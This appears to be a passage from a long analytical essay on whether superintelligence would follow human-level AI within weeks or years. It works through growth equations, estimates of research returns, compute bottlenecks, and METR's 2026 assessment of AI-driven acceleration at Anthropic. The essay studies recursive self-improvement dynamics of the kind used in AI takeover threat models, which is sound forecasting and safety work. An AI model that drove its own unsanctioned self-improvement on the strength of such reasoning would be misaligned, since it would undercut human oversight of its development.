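They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and write that they don't know what comes after it, so it would be wrong to list them as forecasting a gap of decades. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong altogether. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and people will probably disagree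 about whether today's AI agents qualify.

Two scientists quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* have other reasons to doubt a distinct jump. One of them, Jon Crowcroft of Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but says people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. But feedback loops differ hugely in speed, as Yudkowsky's reactor example showed, and in all of Crowcroft's examples a person took part in each round of improvement.

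Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, points out that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so the feeling of being at a turning point is no evidence of one. This is a good reason to distrust announcements that the singularity has begun. But even a perfectly smooth curve takes a definite time to get from one fixed level to another, so the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is still meaningful.

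In autumn 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people worry too much about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks one will happen if it is possible. Halving the speed of AI progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and only a complete halt would prevent it. He also doubts that anyone could easily tell an explosion from current progress. In about three years AI went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. At the present steady pace, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within relatively few years.

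Smith adds that, in either case, the economy may not change at the same pace as AI ability. Businesses tend to adopt a technology when it becomes good enough for their purposes, and productivity in their line of work then rises quickly but briefly. Steady progress in AI could therefore cause many sudden local changes as it passes one threshold after another.

So Smith's argument does not support those who expect decades. It is useful against the assumption that we would be safe without an explosion, since a smooth five-year rise would also end with machines far more capable than us. But he dismisses the few extra years too easily. With five years between human-level AI and superintelligence, people could use one generation of machines, find its faults and correct them before building the next, perhaps several times. In a month they could do this once at most, and even that seems optimistic.

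## Whether research gains can outrun rising difficulty

Better AI speeds up research on AI, but the easiest improvements run out. Once AI does all the research, which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether the returns to research, r, are above or below 1. Published growth rates imply an r anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.3, so the evidence doesn't settle which effect will be stronger. However high r is, superintelligence can't follow human-level AI within days if it needs even one doubling of efficiency and that doubling takes a month.

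### The growth equation

Software efficiency, A, doubles when a new method can train an equally good model with half the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

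Let R stand for research input, meaning the amount of research that goes on in a given month or year. Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for technology in general in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises per unit of time, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the amount of research stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%.

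While people do the research, a company has to keep adding researchers just to hold the growth rate steady. R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, which means that A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R. This ratio is r:

r = λ/β

(When both grow steadily, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so the ratio is the same for either.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives

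growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate and each doubling takes the same time.

So progress can speed up even while ideas become harder to find, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out.

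### Ten doublings

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes one month. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for ten doublings.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 43 years | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 months | 53.5 months |
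| 1 | the same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 32 hours | 3.3 months |

Whether the process takes half a year or four and a half years therefore depends on a modest difference in r. But no value of r can make it shorter than the first doubling, and with λ at 1 the minimum is nearly twice that. If ideas never became harder to find, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all ten would still take just under two months.

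Superintelligence could therefore follow human-level AI within days only if the first doubling also happened within days. To fit ten doublings into a week at r = 2, the first would have to take about two days. If software efficiency now triples each year, as is commonly estimated, it doubles about every seven and a half months, so full automation would immediately have to make research more than a hundred times as fast. Even the one-month doubling in the example assumes an immediate seven- to eightfold speed-up.

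Ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times as efficient, is only an illustration. Nobody knows whether superintelligence is three, ten or thirty doublings beyond human-level AI. The number matters most when r is low. Three doublings take 2.2 months at r = 2 and 4.2 months at r = 0.7, a difference that hardly affects the debate, but ten doublings take sixteen times as long at r = 0.7 as at r = 2.

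Efficiency is also different from intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes models like this one as models of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, since what grows is the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The AI could also work on making its successors cleverer, so the essay treats the result as something of a lower bound. (It uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is a different number but exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

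A thousand times as many researchers of the same ability might be enough for the collective superintelligence that Bostrom described, and would certainly help meet AI Impacts' "vastly cheaper" condition. But the number of doublings may be the wrong measure for a mind of much higher quality.

The example makes two generous assumptions, one of which is that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, with r still at 2, the ten doublings would take 5.2 months instead of 3.3. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in a July 2026 report that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could delay an explosion even after machines do all the research.

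The other assumption is that the AI can use every gain immediately. The Forethought essay calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can accelerate towards infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero. In the example at r = 2, the tenth doubling takes 32 hours. If no doubling could take less than a week, all ten would take about four months, not much longer than without that limit. But if each doubling needed a new three-month training run, all ten would take at least two and a half years, however high r was.

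### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to count how many times efficiency doubled over a period of steady progress and divide by how many times research input doubled.

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research effort rose and research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. The eighteenfold fall in semiconductors that Thorstad cites comes from this paper, and people often take it as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

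For semiconductors, though, it implies a high r. To offset the fall, companies must have increased their research effort about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014. Dividing those doublings by the doublings in research effort gives an r of about 5. If the chips had been able to do the research, progress would have sped up enormously, even though the problems were getting harder. In a hypothetical industry where research effort rose as much but efficiency only quadrupled, r would be just under 0.5.

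Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom's paper to show that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They add that studies of software find the same, including a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and a 2025 report for Forethought by Eth and Davidson. Yet Eth and Davidson also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Both can be true because progress with a fixed research staff slows whenever β is above zero, while automated research speeds up if β is smaller than λ.

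The record for AI software is short, and estimates of its progress vary considerably. Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, triples each year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that it grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For all stages of development together, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while Anson Ho estimated a factor of ten in a February 2026 essay.

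Research input is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. This table divides the logarithm of one growth rate by the logarithm of the other, because the rates compound.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Who estimated it | r if research input doubles each year | r if it triples |
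|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Ho | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The spread nearly matches the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden used in their forecast. The ten doublings in the example would take two and a half months at the top of their range and about 1,500 years at the bottom. The range's geometric midpoint is 1.2, which is also the lowest of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three subfields of AI. A value slightly above 1 seems a fair best guess, but I wouldn't call it a finding.

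Better data would narrow the range of estimates. Companies have published little about the computing behind their models since 2024, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recent progress is due to better software. Company headcounts include sales staff, so they don't show how many people do research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for their own research, which is the input that should grow fastest as research becomes automated.

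A more basic doubt is whether A would keep rising on a fixed stock of computers at all. Researchers don't observe A directly. They usually calculate it as the part of AI progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many of the new methods help mainly at large scale, and an appendix by Cunningham's team illustrates this with an extreme case:

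capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more computers. In that case, an estimate of r from the historical record, when T was growing four- to fivefold a year, would be far higher than the r that applies to an explosion driven by software alone.

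The appendix also offers a less discouraging explanation, which is that companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for other kinds. If computing power stopped growing, they would look for those other kinds, though past data can't show how much they would find.

### Researchers and experiments

So far R has been a single quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. More efficient software can do more thinking on the same computers. Whether those computers can also run enough experiments depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

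Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). With L for the number of researchers, human or AI, and E for the computing available for experiments, a standard formula is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose L and E both start at 1, and automation then multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand while experimental computing stays the same.

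| σ | How well researchers replace experiments | Rise in research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all, since every new idea needs its own test | none |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 32 times |
| 2 | Well | 266 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research input only up to a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, the first thousandfold increase in researchers brings it almost to that ceiling. Adding more would then do almost nothing, and since ideas would still be getting harder to find, progress would slow down. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but R rises only with the square root of A, so r has to be above 2, rather than 1, for progress to speed up. The value of σ could matter more than any of the disagreements about r.

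Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by looking at how companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to researchers' pay. If companies buy much more computing and hire relatively few researchers when computing gets cheaper, computing and researchers can probably replace each other well.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the first, an experiment of a given size stays equally useful over time, and researchers and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent an explosion. In the second, experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and neither researchers nor computing can do much to replace the other. The same evidence supports either conclusion, depending on an assumption that the data can't test. Whitfill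 and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which calls these findings inconclusive in its paper.

The way companies use their computing fits the pessimistic version a little better. Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training runs of released models and the rest for experiments and other work. Chinese companies seem to have similar proportions. Companies evidently find experiments valuable, but they might manage with fewer if they had a million more researchers to plan them.

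A company could find out how much research labour and computing depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. A much cheaper way is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice both. If a manager answered 10%, 15% and 100%, the two inputs would clearly depend on each other. The answers would be guesses, though probably better ones than outsiders can make.

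Even a strict computing bottleneck need not delay superintelligence by decades, because the stock of computers isn't fixed. At 3.3 times a year, experimental computing would grow a thousandfold in a little under six years. Better AI also brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and expect it to be slower than the software loop. Computing also can't keep growing at the present pace indefinitely, since spending on chips would eventually use up the whole economy. A shortage of computing is therefore a good argument against a gap of weeks, but a much weaker one against a gap of five or ten years.

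### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress can already keep accelerating without any added people or computers. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product must be above 1:

returns to research × rise in research effort per unit of AI capability × rise in AI capability per unit of software efficiency

They used 1 for the returns to research, reasoning that efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They took the third number, 6.5, from Epoch's data. At that value, each doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points to the index.

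They had almost no evidence for the middle number, so they calculated how large it would have to be to meet the growth equation's break-even condition. When r is 1, that condition is met if each doubling of software efficiency doubles research productivity. This requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

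For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham's team concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. With these figures, the product of the three numbers is 0.56, so the feedback would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain one.

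The answer is quite sensitive to the values assumed. This table shows the results for other values, with research input still tripling each year.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 times are the low and high ends of what technical workers reported in a METR survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers are only part of what research needs, which favours the upper rows. On the other hand, Ho's tenfold estimate for software progress would reverse the conclusion if the fourfold gain were real. (Research input may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower r again.)

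The average over 16 points also doesn't show when the gain came. If all of it came with the last eight points, the return on those was about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also allowed for an acceleration that starts and then fades. Suppose a model's training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

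Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers think such agents have so far found only the easy improvements, like apples on the lower branches. If a robot can't reach the upper branches, picking faster lets it finish sooner but doesn't increase the number of apples it can pick.

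The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), thinks the loop is much weaker. He estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If he means strength in the same sense as Cunningham's team, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, and their formula gives a value in that range for a productivity gain of 1.4 times.

Naam's scepticism rests largely on diminishing returns and on OpenAI's records of its own research, where AI could reliably finish only tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Benchmarks had suggested it could handle tasks that take several hours. Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

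Both estimates describe a loop in which people still do much of the work. The interval between human-level AI and superintelligence begins later, when AI can do all of the work and the number of AI researchers rises directly with A. The strength of the loop is then r, if experiments don't slow it down. A loop that is too weak in 2026 is therefore good evidence that an explosion hadn't started by then, but poor evidence about what would happen after human-level AI. Naam expects AI to improve itself without help eventually, but he doubts that this would lead to an explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough, which amounts to saying that r would be below 1. That is possible, though the record of software progress doesn't show it.

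The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at research spending in a November 2026 post, *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has required more spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

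The main input here is spending, which is hard to interpret because nobody has a price index for AI research. The cost of computing falls quickly but salaries don't, so a rise in spending isn't the same as a rise in research input. The history of chips also shows that rising difficulty alone doesn't determine whether research gains can outrun it. Garicano and Imas's finding is a reason to lower one's estimate of r, but how far depends on how fast efficiency grew relative to spending.

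*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two effects that r combines. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it already has. In the paper's model, a software-driven explosion needs both to improve fast enough, since neither can make up for the other. People would still limit the pace if some tasks couldn't be automated, however efficient AI became. If AI could do every task but didn't become more efficient, a fixed stock of computers could never run more AI researchers.

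He estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is almost exactly on the borderline. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input. The 49% is a fair summary of how little we can conclude from the data, but it depends on the model being right, and it isn't an estimate of how long an explosion would take.

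The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view from Naam. In a passage Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved quickly because it could practise on problems whose answers a machine can check. He also calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about fifty times as much work each week.

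This claim is about the initial speed-up, so it affects how long the first doubling takes. If efficiency now doubles every seven and a half months and λ is 0.5, fifty times the research makes progress about seven times as fast, and the first doubling takes about a month, as in the example. If λ is 1, the first doubling takes less than five days, and at r = 2 all ten doublings take about 15 days. This is one of the few ways to get an interval of weeks from figures that someone has proposed. But the same computers would also have to run fifty times as many experiments, or the researchers would have to be able to do without the extra experiments.

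## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop exists, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, because the acceleration may continue, level off or fade.

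### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

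METR calls this access unprecedented, but it had limits. Anthropic denied a few requests for data, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster.

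Readers can therefore see the main test results but can't check most of the reasoning about what caused them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi says he thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it all.

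METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also depends on AI companies for future access. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, since a finding of fast progress may please a company's investors but alarm its regulators.

### The test scores

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. This table gives the results, along with an earlier estimate that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

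| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range when METR analysed the data in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old rate, or nearly two years of progress in one year. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

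The range across methods is wider than the confidence interval, and at its low end, 1.1 times the old rate, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 published with Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi explains that these models matter because they continued the steeper trend. That makes it much harder to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. A single jump might come from one good idea, which wouldn't imply a feedback loop. However, a few models from one company are limited evidence.

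METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own series would be the better guide. It is also possible that Anthropic sped up more than its competitors.

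The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, mostly ones with answers that a machine or person can easily check. METR is less sure how much faster AI is improving at other work. It also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. But the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in practice.

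### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. It reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but METR is confident it wasn't growing faster than before. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI probably did play a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

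The argument about duration depends on ideas becoming harder to find. A breakthrough raises the scores once, and the next improvement is at least as hard as it would have been without it. To maintain twice the old pace for a year, a company must keep increasing its research effort faster than it used to. AI labour is an obvious candidate for the extra effort. But reaching that conclusion by elimination requires a good list of alternative explanations, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence outsiders would need to judge that list.

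The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

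METR had objected to such evidence before. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found a staff survey to be weak evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Wording also made a large difference in METR's own survey of AI users (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

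Code output is easier to measure than productivity but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

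People were still running the research, whatever the exact gain. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so. The acceleration so far therefore comes from people using very capable AI assistants, which differs from the situation after human-level AI.

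### Anthropic's response

Anthropic largely accepted METR's findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that he had reached many of the same conclusions and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

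Anthropic had a particular reason to care whether the figure was above or below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation by AI be a plausible cause.

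In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

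The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the true figure might be 1.3 or 3. But a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than the company privately believed.

By early November Anthropic was warning potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it told the potential investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, and that Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The second statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it comes from the company whose data METR used,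 so it doesn't independently confirm METR's result.

### Why a doubling would take much faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, explains why in three steps.

First, progress comes from both better software and more training compute, and METR found that training compute was growing no faster than before. Suppose each used to account for half of all progress. For total progress to double while compute contributes the same amount, software's contribution has to triple, from half the old total to one and a half times it. If software used to account for two-thirds, its contribution has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are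 uncertain.

Secondly, finding better software takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra uses a simple formula that gives the two equal weight:

research output = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If AI increases only the labour, then tripling the output takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company that has worked at twice its old pace for months needs more labour to maintain that pace than it needed to reach it. Cotra therefore raises the labour estimate to about ten times, with a wide margin of error. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. That is better than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

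Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some version of the formula would have matched almost any answer the staff gave. The second step is very sensitive to the weight on labour. If labour counted for only a third of research output, the necessary gain would be 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. If it counted for two-thirds, the gain would be about 3 to 5 times.

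### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts, mainly because of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's numbers give nearly the same figure. Growth was 1.9 times the old rate, and if AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This speedup puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

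The project had not expected this. In forecasts updated less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The main reason is probably that, as Cotra explains, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress takes an enormous gain in labour in a model that requires computing for experiments. Few of the simulated histories had AI good enough to provide that gain by 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but call their analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion.

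Other forecasters had also expected less. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

A measurement this unlikely under the model could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. If the true acceleration were 1.3, METR's low figure, AI's share would multiply the pace by only about 1.24, and the old model would need much smaller changes. Lifland and colleagues mostly trusted the measurement and then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive.

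| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

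The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. All of them extend recent trends, and most of the recent data come from Anthropic or from METR's work there. The last method gives the earliest date and is the most fragile. Even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs reached the observed speed-up, so the forecast depends on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had considered extreme in August. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

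All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

These two forecasts imply a short gap between the milestones. Suppose SAR has a 75% chance of arriving during 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. (The 75% is an assumption, since "probably" covers a range.) TED-AI must then follow before the year ends in two-thirds of the cases where SAR arrives in 2027. If SAR is equally likely to arrive in any month of the year and the gap is always the same length, the gap is four months. It is a little over six months if TED-AI's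 chance is 35%, and less than two months if it is 65%. If SAR is more likely to arrive late in the year, as most of the simpler methods suggest, the gap must be even shorter.

But TED-AI is roughly what this debate means by human-level AI, apart from physical work, so the calculation covers the last few months before human-level AI and not the interval between it and superintelligence. The update does cite one calculation that reaches further, a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can drive an explosion. Cotra gets a similar result by assuming that the acceleration compounds and extrapolating it naively. Since human-level AI doesn't exist yet, superintelligence within a year would mean an interval of less than a year. Both results assume that the feedback will keep getting stronger, which is what the rest of the debate is about.

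### Signs of a smaller effect

Evidence of a doubling is much weaker outside Anthropic. On Epoch's public index, which tracks the best released model from any company, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so a doubling would have meant about 28.

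This doesn't refute METR, because the public index leaves out unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence that Anthropic's acceleration has lasted. The two records of OpenAI's scores in the comparison also concern a different company from Anthropic. If Anthropic has really doubled its pace, its releases should soon raise the public index clearly above the old trend. If they don't, the most likely explanation will be that Anthropic was partly catching up after a slow period, a possibility METR mentions.

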